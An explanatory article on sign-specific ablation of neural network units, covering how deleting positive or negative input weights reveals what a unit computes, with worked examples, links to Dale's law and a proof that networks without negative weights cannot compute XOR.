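# Ablating positive or negative input weights to test what a neural network unit does: method, interpretation and limits

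## Units, signed weights and ablation

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Training sets the weights, some positive and some negative. A larger input pushes the unit's output up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. In a network that classifies photographs, one unit may end up responding strongly to dogs. That response could come from its positive weights, its negative weights or both. Sign-specific ablation is a fairly direct way to investigate this. Researchers delete all the unit's weights of one sign, keep the rest and see how its responses change, then do the same with the other sign.

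### What a unit computes

A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ first computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Each wᵢ is an input weight, and the bias b is a constant that the unit adds to the weighted sum. The total z is the pre-activation, and the product wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of input i on a given image. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to z. In many image classifiers this is the rectifier, or ReLU, y = max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Without a nonlinear function, stacking units would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

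Here is an invented unit that detects dogs. Its output is simple enough to calculate by hand. Its four inputs come from earlier units that detect fur, floppy ears, wheels and grass, and its bias is −1. The first of two example photographs shows a dog on a lawn, and the second shows a car with a sheepskin seat cover.

| Input | Weight | Dog: input value | Dog: contribution | Car: input value | Car: contribution |
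|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +3 | 2 | +6 | 1 | +3 |
| Floppy ear | +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Grass | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Pre-activation z | | | 4 | | −2 |
| Output after the rectifier | | | 4 | | 0 |

On the dog photograph, the positive weights activate the unit. On the car photograph, the sheepskin contributes +3, which is enough to overcome the bias, and only the −4 from the wheels keeps the output at zero. So if "responding to dogs" includes staying inactive for cars with sheepskin upholstery, the negative weights are arguably partly responsible for it.

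Engineers arrange units in layers. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, and each later layer takes them from the layer before. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit receives input from only a small patch, and copies of it with identical weights cover the rest of the picture. The unit and its copies form a channel.

The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class and usually no rectifier. The pre-activation of such a unit is the output score for its class, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

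pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits are 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the cat logit drops to 0, the dog probability rises to about 0.79, although the dog unit has not changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes logits as the evidence for each class and warns that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely. The dog logit is therefore a better measure than the dog probability of what the dog unit's own weights do.

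Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, proved that a network with no negative weights, however large, cannot approximate every continuous function if its nonlinear functions never decrease. The rectifier meets this condition. Raising an input to such a network can never lower any pre-activation, so it can never lower the output. Biases don't change this, because they are the same for every input.

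XOR equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with no negative weights and with activation functions that never decrease cannot compute it, because the network's output with both inputs on must be at least as high as its output with one on, whereas XOR is lower with both on. Wang and colleagues illustrate XOR with a deer that can eat leaves that are green and curved or red and straight, while green straight leaves and red curved ones are toxic. In their example, flipping the sign of a single weight lets a small network solve XOR. The theorem shows that negative weights matter somewhere in a network, but experiments are needed to find out what they do in a particular trained unit.

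### Excitation, inhibition and Dale's law

Positive and negative weights resemble the excitatory and inhibitory signals that neurons send across synapses. In mammals, the transmitter glutamate typically excites the receiving neuron and GABA inhibits it, as *Analytical approaches to examine gamma-aminobutyric acid and glutamate vesicular co-packaging* explains. Positive weights are therefore called "excitatory-like" and negative weights "inhibitory-like". The rectifier fits the comparison too, since a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

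Units differ from biological neurons in their outputs. Dale's law, which John Eccles named in the 1950s after the physiologist Henry Dale, began as a claim about which transmitters a neuron releases. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) gives the simpler version that modelers use: each neuron has a fixed excitatory or inhibitory identity, so all its outgoing effects share one sign. The law doesn't restrict a neuron's inputs. A cortical neuron receives excitation from some cells and inhibition from others, and the dog unit, with input weights of both signs, resembles it in that respect.

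The wheel detector differs from a biological neuron because it has a weight of −2 to the dog unit and could also have a weight of +3 to a car unit in the same layer. A neuron that follows Dale's law could produce both effects only indirectly, for instance by exciting an inhibitory neuron that inhibits the dog cell. Deleting the dog unit's negative weights removes only some of the connections into one unit. This is a poor imitation of switching off the brain's inhibitory cells, because an ordinary network has no such cells and the units that sent the deleted connections may still be exciting other units.

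Weights in a network can also change sign during training, whereas a synapse in the brain generally keeps its sign. *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes an exception in some neurons deep in the mouse brain that release glutamate and GABA together. Li and colleagues paired stimulation of these neurons with a reward or a punishment. The synapses became more inhibitory after a switch from punishment to reward, and more excitatory after the reverse switch. Li still expects synapses in most of the brain to keep their sign.

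The sign of a transmitter's effect can also depend on the species. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of the fruit fly's brain, treats glutamate as inhibitory. It assumes that each neuron uses one transmitter at all its outgoing synapses, but only provisionally, because some fly neurons are known exceptions. Dale's law is therefore a good rule of thumb, and a model that obeys it strictly is also a simplification.

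Some researchers build Dale's principle into artificial networks, but others have mostly left it out because it impairs learning, according to Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*. But *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the constraint can help networks whose units feed back into one another. Abel and Ullman replace each mixed-sign unit with a small circuit that has two non-negative output channels, one for the positive part of the signal and one for the negative part. Their networks beat comparable ordinary ones on Tiny ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Standard image classifiers do not have this constraint.

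### Ablation as an intervention

To ablate part of a system is to remove or silence it and observe what changes. The method comes from brain research. In the early nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains to test Franz Gall's idea that separate regions serve separate mental functions. Animals without a cerebellum lost their balance and coordination, and animals without a cerebrum lost motor function and judgment, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. (Gall was not impressed. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he asked how anyone could be certain that the effects stopped at the part removed.)

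Later, Paul Broca and Karl Wernicke linked damage in patients' brains to the abilities they had lost. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgery removed mainly his hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* identifies the causal link between brain and behavior as the main strength of this approach.

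Recording activity gives weaker evidence. It can show that a brain region becomes active whenever an animal does something, but confirming that the region helps cause the behavior requires interfering with it, as *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, explains. Recording can also mislead someone studying the dog unit. The unit's grass input has a negative weight, so deleting that input raises its output on the lawn photograph from 4 to 6. But if most of the dogs in a photo collection are standing on grass, the grass detector will tend to be on when the dog unit responds, and someone who only records activity may well conclude that grass helps to drive the unit.

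An experimenter can look up any weight in an artificial network. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that experimenters can also measure every unit's activity on any stimulus and ablate exactly the part they want. In living brains, by contrast, removing a single neuron is technically difficult.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) published one of the best-known early ablation studies of networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They held the output of single units, or of whole channels, at zero in three networks, including one trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested whether selective units, those that respond much more to one class than to the others, matter most for accuracy, and found that mostly they did not. In networks trained on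 CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from removing it was negative, at −0.43. Later studies disagreed with one another about this, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that they could have conflicted because they relied on removing one unit at a time.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits. They removed units one by one by setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Some ablations improved part of the network's performance. For example, removing one unit lowered overall accuracy but increased the number of fives the network recognized.

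Their network had no biases, so a unit with no incoming weights output zero. With a positive bias, the unit would still have output a constant. In a larger network, Meyes and colleagues set the biases to zero along with the incoming weights. Sign-specific ablation changes this method slightly by zeroing only the incoming weights of one sign.

Ablating whole units has since become routine. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for understanding networks, lists zero and the removed part's average value as the usual replacements. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silences 26 audio-model units that respond to both classical music and jazz, and compares the damage with that from silencing 26 random units.

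### Feature visualization

Researchers use feature visualization to see which part of the dog a unit has lost, because a drop in accuracy does not show this. The method searches for an image that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. The search starts from random noise. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, then adjusts the image to increase it. Without constraints, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. To prevent this, researchers may, for example, penalize very fine patterns or require that the image still work after a slight shift or rotation. A single image can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit whose first synthetic image, with eyes and downward curves, suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce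 several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. The real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. With sign-specific ablation, researchers can make one image for the intact unit and one after each ablation, then compare them to see what is missing.

### Who removes one sign at a time

*Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) reports an early version of this method in ten small networks trained on a logical AND task. Each network had 50 units and 2,500 connections among them. The experiment removed increasing shares of only the positive or only the negative connections to test whether the task depended more on one sign.

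In vision research, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, object to the usual account of a rabbit detector as simply the sum of detectors for legs, ears and eyes, because it leaves out negative weights, which make up about half of the weights in a typical deep network. They use "virtual lesioning" of inhibitory connections to test whether inhibition allows a unit to be selective about its excitatory features. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, instead look for the smallest set of connections that still recognizes a given category. They prune positive and negative connections separately so that neither sign dominates.

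Many language models replace the rectifier with a smooth function that lets some negative signal through. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) test whether the model uses this negative range and, if so, for what. They leave the weights alone and set a unit's pre-activation to zero whenever it is negative. This ablation depends on the sign of the total input rather than the signs of the individual weights. In the dog unit, it would change the car's pre-activation from −2 to 0 and leave the dog's at 4, with all four weights still in place.

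The fullest use of the method is in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, 2026), which tests whether positive and negative weights carry different visual content. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce remove one sign of input at a time in ImageNet classifiers and use feature visualization to see how the preferred image changes. They then apply the same test to models they fitted to the responses of neurons in areas V1, V4 and IT of the monkey visual system. Part of their motivation is Dale's law. The brain keeps excitation and inhibition in separate cells, but standard classifiers don't have this constraint. If the two signs still carry different visual content in a trained network, neuroscientists have a specific pattern to look for in the inhibitory input to real neurons.

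## How sign-specific ablation is carried out

Sign-specific ablation is easiest in the last layer of a classifier, where a unit's weighted sum plus bias is already the score for its class. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce did most of their work there, testing 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each network. They removed the weights of each sign gradually as well as completely, because removing them all at once cannot show whether the effect comes from a few large weights or many small ones.

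### The procedure

1. Choose a unit and measure its intact responses to a fixed set of stimuli.
2. Split its input weights into a positive set and a negative set. The bias belongs to neither and stays in place.
3. Sort each set by magnitude, largest first.
4. Pick an ablation strength α between 0 and 1. Working down one of the sorted lists, set weights to zero until the removed ones make up at least a share α of that set's summed magnitude.
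5. Measure the unit again, restore the weights, and do the same to the other set.
6. Repeat with larger values of α until each set is gone.

In symbols, if S is the set of weights of one sign, sorted so that |w₁| ≥ |w₂| ≥ …, the experimenter removes the first k weights, where k is the smallest number for which

(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) / Σ_S |w| ≥ α

So α = 0 removes nothing and α = 1 removes every weight of that sign. (Mean ablation would use each input's average value instead of zero.)

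Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller usually work in the opposite order, deleting the least important connections first and stopping before performance suffers. Andrade and colleagues did this for each ImageNet category in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The resulting circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. Removing the largest weights first makes the damage visible early, which suits an experimenter who wants to know what those weights do.

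### One unit by hand

Take a unit with six inputs, followed by a rectifier:

z = 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.6x₄ − 0.3x₅ − 0.1x₆ − 0.1

The three test stimuli are A = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), B = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and C = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The positive weights sum to 1.5 and the negative weights to −1.0.

| Weights removed | Share of that sign removed | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
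| None | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −0.6, −0.3 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| All negative | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The intact unit prefers A. Without its positive weights, it is silent. Without its negative weights, it responds to all three stimuli and prefers B, which turns on every input. The intact unit responds weakly to B only because the negative weights cancel 1.0 of the 1.5 that the positive weights supply. In the gradual version, the unit still prefers A after losing the −0.6 weight and switches to B only after losing the −0.3 weight too.

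At α = 0.5 the experimenter can't remove exactly half of either total, because only whole weights can be deleted. Deleting the 0.8 weight removes 0.53 of the positive total, and deleting the −0.6 weight removes 0.60 of the negative total. Setting α = 0.01 would remove the same two weights. This matters much less in a real classifier such as AlexNet, where each output unit has 4,096 inputs and a single weight barely changes the share removed. For units with few inputs, it is better to plot results against the share actually removed than against α.

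Another way to get a graded ablation is to shrink the weights. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* describes cutting selected inhibitory weights by 50% in 20 trained recurrent networks. Halving all the negative weights of the unit in the worked example gives outputs of 1.15, 0.9 and 0.25. This removes exactly half of the total negative weight, but because it weakens every negative connection, it doesn't show which ones were responsible for the effect.

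### What to remove

Deleting a unit's positive or negative weights shows how it would respond to any stimulus without them. To answer a narrower question, such as why the unit responded as it did to one photograph, the experimenter removes a contribution, wᵢxᵢ, rather than a weight.

Inputs that come from a rectifier are never negative, so each contribution is either zero or has the same sign as its weight. Removing all the negative contributions to a unit therefore has the same effect as removing all its negative weights. If only some are removed, the effect can depend on whether they are ranked by contribution or by weight. On stimulus A, the only active input with a negative weight is the sixth, whose weight is −0.1. Ranking by contribution removes this weight first and raises the output from 1.1 to 1.2. Ranking by weight removes the −0.6 weight first, which doesn't change the output because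 that input is inactive on A.

A unit several layers before the output has no single weight to the class score, so researchers have to estimate its contribution. A common method fades the image in from a baseline, such as a blank picture, and adds up the unit's influence along the way:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aⱼ) (daⱼ/dt) dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image, aⱼ is the activity of unit j and y is the class score. The first factor is how strongly the score depends on the unit at t, and the second is how fast the unit's activity changes with t. If everything that reaches the output passes through a layer, the contributions of all the units in that layer add up to the image's score minus the baseline's. For a single weighted sum and a baseline of zeros, the formula reduces to wᵢxᵢ.

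In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much channels contributed to the highest class score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The same channel can raise the score at one place in a photograph and lower it at another, so they summed its positive and negative contributions separately. They warn that the sign of a contribution describes a net effect on the output, not the sign of the weights.

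Treating positive and negative units separately can still miss contributions that cancel between a unit and the output. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a unit in a small digit classifier that was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. They traced all 16,384 paths from the unit to that score and found large positive and large negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Ranking units by net contribution would put this one near the bottom of either the positive or the negative list. Contributions also differ from ablation results because they describe the network as it is, rather than comparing it with an altered network. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce combine the two when they go beyond the output layer, using gradient-based contributions in place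 of weights and then ablating the largest.

A coarser option is to remove whole input channels. This tests what a channel does for the network, since removing it affects every unit it feeds. In ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen for their part in recognizing black widow spiders. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. When they ran the reverse test and kept only the selected channels, the network could classify only the target class accurately. Complete sign-specific ablation of a single unit already includes such a reverse test, because deleting all the negative weights is the same as keeping only the positive ones and the bias.

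The outgoing weights of a whole channel rarely all have the same sign, though. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, built a classifier that separates faces from other images using edge filters modeled on cells in visual area V1. At the finest scale, each of 16 filter types has 361 copies spread over the image, and each copy has its own trained weight, which can be positive or negative. Deleting one filter type could easily remove weights of both signs. To test the effect of sign, the experimenter would have to pick channels whose outgoing weights mostly have the same sign.

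Finally, one can set negative pre-activations to zero, as Kong and colleagues did to test whether language models use that part of a unit's signal. This would not change the output of the unit in the worked example, because its rectifier already sets negative values to zero.

### Matching the two ablations

If removing some positive weights changes a unit more than removing some negative ones, the positive weights may matter more, or the experimenter may have removed more of them. To rule out the second explanation, the two ablations must be the same size, which can reasonably be defined in several ways.

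- **Equal number of weights** is the simplest, but a handful of large weights counts the same as a handful of tiny ones.
- **Equal share of magnitude** is what α provides. Each sign loses the same proportion of its own total, even if one total is much bigger. In the worked unit, complete removal takes away 1.5 on the positive side and only 1.0 on the negative side.
- **Equal absolute magnitude** corrects for this, at the price of leaving some of the larger set in place when the smaller one is gone.
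- **Equal average contribution** also takes account of how active the inputs are. A heavy weight on an input that is almost always off counts for little.

These rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Removing the −0.6 weight from the unit in the worked example changes the outputs for A, B and C by 0, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.33. The next step is to look for a positive ablation of the same size.

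| Matching rule | Positive weights removed | Outputs for A, B, C | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number | 0.8 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal share (α = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Equal absolute magnitude (nearest) | 0.5 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal average contribution | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.30 |

The positive ablation has the larger effect when the two ablations are matched by number or share, but the negative one does when they are matched by absolute magnitude or average contribution. The contribution match is exact because the removed weights on each side contribute 0.4 in absolute value. The fourth input is on in two of the three stimuli, so the −0.6 weight contributes −0.4 on average, while the 0.5 and 0.2 weights contribute 0.33 and 0.07. The magnitude match is only approximate because no set of positive weights adds up to 0.6, but removing 0.5 and 0.2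 together gives the same average change as removing 0.5 alone.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found about as many positive as negative input weights per unit. Matching by number and matching by share should therefore be fairly similar in their networks, unless a few large weights make up much more of the total magnitude for one sign than for the other. Neither rule accounts for how active the inputs are.

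This can be a serious omission, as Turner, Wu and Batson show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They calculated the combined weight from each word fragment to the score of every next fragment, then estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions. The largest weight from the fragment "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight has about a thousand times less effect than the most effective weights from "IN". For all weights from "IN", the median magnitude is about a third of the largest, but the median effect is 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect.

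The same model has a feature that responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but their combined contribution with a second pathway is roughly constant. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace characters. When those characters appear, the feature needs more input from elsewhere to respond, so it doesn't respond strongly to them. An experimenter who matched positive and negative weights by magnitude would therefore compare weights that mostly act like a bias with weights that give the feature much of its selectivity.

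Matching by effect requires data, and the result depends on the stimuli. If stimulus C were ten times as common as A and B, the average contributions in the worked unit would be different and so would the match. Using more than one matching rule is a sensible precaution. If the same sign matters more under every rule, the choice of rule is not producing the result. Ablations can also be matched by damage. Kong and colleagues enlarged a comparison group until ablating it raised the model's prediction error by as much as the ablation under study, then compared which abilities the model lost in each case.

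### What to measure

The unit's own **response** is the most direct measure, but it depends heavily on the choice of stimuli. Anyone who tested the unit in the worked example only on A would see the output rise from 1.1 to 1.2 without the negative weights and conclude that those weights hardly matter. The rectifier can also hide a change. Removing the positive weights lowers the pre-activation for C from −0.2 to −1.0, but the output is zero both times. Recording the pre-activation alongside the output makes such changes visible.

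**Accuracy** shows whether a change matters for the task, but an overall figure can hide large differences between classes. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, the ablation that lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points lowered it by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, about 30 on 6 and 8, and less than 10 on each of the others. Accuracy on one class can also be misleading in a sign-specific ablation. Suppose an experimenter deletes the negative weights of the dog output unit, and the unit's inputs are never negative. The dog score can then only stay the same or rise, so accuracy on dog pictures cannot fall and may well improve, even if the network starts to label cats and cars as dogs. The experimenter therefore has to count these false alarms too.

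The **preferred image** shows what kind of visual content has changed. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce produced 20 images per unit for each ablation, using two image generators, one of them better at realistic objects. Their search for these images tries variations and keeps those that raise the unit's response. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a living neuron. They then used several other networks to measure how much the images changed after ablation. They also used an object detector to check whether the images still contained a recognizable object, which gives some idea of what changed.

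This readout is poor at showing the effect of negative weights, because a search for the strongest response tends to avoid whatever inhibits the unit. If the search could set each input of the worked unit anywhere between 0 and 1, it would turn on the first three and turn off the rest, for an output of 1.4. Removing the negative weights leaves this maximum unchanged, but the last three inputs no longer matter, so the search can set them to any value. If the positive weights are removed instead, the output is zero for every stimulus and the search has nothing to improve. It can still work on the pre-activation, but the best it can find is a stimulus that leaves the inputs with negative weights off. The resulting image may show the absence of inhibiting inputs rather than what the unit detects.

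For a neuron model, the natural measure is the predicted firing rate, which researchers can compare with recordings. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* tests a model of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, with and without inhibitory contributions. Restricting the model to excitatory contributions lowered the median correlation with recorded responses from 0.71 to 0.62 on the training data and from 0.60 to 0.52 on the test data. The model was trained under this restriction, so the excitatory contributions could partly compensate for the missing inhibition. Deleting negative weights from a trained model allows no such compensation, so the loss could be larger. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the response. Adding ten spikes per second to every prediction would not change the correlation, although an increase of this kind is one of the more likely effects of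 removing inhibition.

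## Why the two ablations have unequal effects in a rectified unit

A unit usually responds less after losing its positive weights and more after losing its negative ones. If its inputs come from rectifiers, this has to happen whatever the unit has learned, even if its weights are random. Before interpreting the difference between the two ablations, it helps to work out how much of it comes from the arithmetic alone.

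### What the arithmetic guarantees

Let E⁺ be the sum of the contributions that reach the unit through positive weights, and E⁻ the sum of those that reach it through negative weights:

E⁺ = Σ wᵢxᵢ over all wᵢ > 0

E⁻ = Σ wᵢxᵢ over all wᵢ < 0

z = E⁺ + E⁻ + b

Because inputs from a rectifier are never negative, E⁺ is never below zero and E⁻ is never above it. Deleting all the positive weights leaves a pre-activation of E⁻ + b, and deleting all the negative weights leaves E⁺ + b. On every stimulus, then,

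E⁻ + b ≤ b and E⁺ + b ≥ z

After the positive weights are removed, the pre-activation can't exceed the bias, and after the negative weights are removed instead, it can't fall below its original value. A fall in response after the first ablation and a rise after the second are therefore expected from the arithmetic alone.

Partial ablations follow the same rule. Deleting another positive weight either lowers the pre-activation or leaves it unchanged, while deleting another negative weight either raises it or leaves it unchanged. If the response to a fixed set of stimuli rises as more positive weights are deleted, or falls as more negative weights are deleted, either the code has a bug or an input can go below zero.

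The bias matters because both ablations leave it in place. If it is zero or negative, a unit followed by a rectifier outputs zero on every stimulus once its positive weights are removed, as in the six-input unit worked by hand. If the bias is positive, the unit can still respond, up to the value of the bias, and can still be selective: it would be active by default and turn off when something it has a negative weight for appears. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this encoding an absence, because the presence of a concept lowers the unit's activation. They point out that such a unit needs a source of positive drive, since otherwise there is no activation to lower. The bias is one possible source. Another feature can also supply the drive, but normally through a positive weight, which the positive ablation would remove.

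An experiment has to determine how large the changes are, which stimuli they affect and whether the unit's ranking of stimuli changes, because the inequalities do not specify any of these.

### The choice of stimuli

Which ablation has the larger effect can depend on the stimuli. Suppose a unit has no bias, E⁺ is 1, 2 or 3, E⁻ is −1, −2 or −3, and all nine combinations are equally common. This unit favors neither sign. Its preferred stimulus has E⁺ = 3 and E⁻ = −1, which gives an output of 2.

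| Weights removed | Average change in pre-activation, all nine stimuli | Average change in output, all nine stimuli | Change in output, preferred stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | −2 | −0.44 | −2 |
| All negative | +2 | +1.56 | +1 |

Before the rectifier, the two ablations have equal and opposite effects. After it, the negative ablation appears to have more than three times the effect of the positive one, because the intact unit outputs zero on six of the nine stimuli and the positive ablation can't reduce its response on those stimuli any further. On the preferred stimulus, however, the positive weights seem to matter twice as much as the negative ones.

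The flip happens because choosing stimuli for a high response also selects for low inhibition. A unit's negative weights will tend to have little effect when it is tested on the photographs that activate it most, even if those weights keep it from responding to thousands of others. Testing on a broad sample of images is therefore safer.

### Preferred images after an ablation

The same problem is worse in feature visualization. Because the inequalities hold for every image, the highest pre-activation that a search can find without the positive weights can't exceed the highest for the intact unit, which can't exceed the highest without the negative weights.

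With no positive weights left, the best possible score is the bias, and any image that contains none of the negatively weighted features reaches it. In AlexNet's output layer, that would mean turning off roughly half of a unit's inputs. The other half, including those that used to drive the unit towards its class, no longer affect the score. Many images therefore score equally well, and few of them will look like a recognizable object. An unrecognizable result is to be expected, so it is weak evidence that the positive weights have some special connection to objects.

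Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that removing positive inputs disrupts the object in the preferred image, and the arithmetic predicts at least some of that. Their other finding, that removing negative inputs mainly alters background textures, is harder to explain. Without the negative weights, the search no longer has to avoid the features those weights penalized, so the image can change, but no inequality implies that the change should appear in the background.

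A fairer comparison would search separately for the image that makes E⁺ as large as possible and the image that makes E⁻ as negative as possible. Hesse and colleagues propose a similar search for the image that minimizes the unit's pre-activation.

A small hand-built motion detector, modeled on cells in the fly's visual system, illustrates the idea. One of its outputs adds left-to-right motion with a weight of 1 and subtracts right-to-left motion with a weight of −1. The image patch that activates this output most shows only left-to-right motion, so someone who looked only at that patch would miss half of what the output does. The patch that activates it least shows right-to-left motion. A second output averages both directions with weights of 0.5. Its lowest activation is zero, and minimizing it reveals no inhibition because it has no negative weights.

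### Inputs that can be negative

This argument assumes that a unit's inputs are never negative. Some networks replace the rectifier with tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A negative weight multiplied by a negative input gives a positive contribution, so in these networks negative weights can drive a unit just as positive ones can.

Suppose a unit has one weight of +2, one of −2 and no bias. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the positive weight alone can raise the pre-activation to 2, but the negative weight alone can't raise it above 0. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, either weight alone can raise it to 2, the positive one with an input of 1 and the negative one with an input of −1. A search for the preferred image can then find an input that activates the unit after either ablation.

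In a tanh network, the sign of a single weight is somewhat arbitrary. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. It does, however, change which group the unit falls into when a later unit's inputs are sorted by sign. The same reversal fails with a rectifier, because flipping the sign of the pre-activation sets an active unit's output to zero.

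So the built-in asymmetry should disappear with tanh, and Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce did find that the difference between the two signs vanishes in networks with non-rectified activations. (The argument concerns the values that inputs can take. If a network's tanh units happened to be positive on nearly all photographs, their weights would again act mostly according to sign, and some asymmetry could remain.)

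Other functions fall in between. The leaky rectifier multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so most of the asymmetry should remain. Hesse and colleagues note a complication for both tanh and the leaky rectifier: a unit's negative output could indicate that something is present, and maximizing and minimizing would then swap meanings. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, has a minimum of about −0.17. A unit with GELU inputs and no positive weights can therefore exceed its bias, but by no more than 0.17 times the summed magnitude of its negative weights.

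A smooth function can also give a unit different outputs for different negative pre-activations, and Kong and colleagues show that language models use these differences. Setting negative pre-activations to zero in a particular group of units substantially lowered the models' accuracy on two tests of grammar. These units give similar inputs distinct negative values, especially for grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions. The effect was strongest in early layers. It is therefore risky to treat a negative pre-activation in such a model as if the unit had no output.

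### What a network cannot do without negative weights

The bounds describe single responses. Wang and colleagues use a similar argument to prove, in a few lines, their theorem about whole networks without negative weights.

Write x ≤ y if no entry of the input x is larger than the matching entry of y. In a layer whose weights are all zero or more, the pre-activations of unit i for the two inputs differ by

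zᵢ(y) − zᵢ(x) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(yⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0

Suppose that no weight in the network is negative and that x ≤ y in every component. If we subtract a unit's weighted sum for x from its weighted sum for y, the bias cancels and every remaining term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so the sum for y is at least as large. An activation function that never decreases preserves this order, and so does each later layer. Therefore F(x) ≤ F(y), where F is the function that the whole network computes.

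For XOR, every network with this ordering, whatever its size, has an error of at least 0.5 on some input. If the error were below 0.5 on every input, F(1,0) would be above 0.5 and F(1,1) below it, which contradicts the ordering. A network that always outputs 0.5, regardless of its inputs, has a worst-case error of exactly 0.5, which matches this minimum.

The proof extends to convolutional networks, since a convolution is also a weighted sum. It still holds with max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, and with skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one. Wang and colleagues also show that a network of this kind can't respond only within a closed region of its input space. For example, if its input was a number that grows with an object's size, the network couldn't pick out medium-sized objects while rejecting both small and large ones, because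 its output can only rise or stay the same as that number rises.

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover GELU, which decreases for some negative inputs. It also doesn't imply that a nervous system without inhibition is useless. They mention jellyfish, whose synapses are all excitatory but which still swim slowly while feeding and escape quickly from a strong touch, apparently by means other than inhibition.

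With one negative weight, two hidden units are enough to compute XOR:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), y is 0, 1, 1 and 0. If an experimenter deletes the weight of −2, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the negative weight affects the output only for (1,1).

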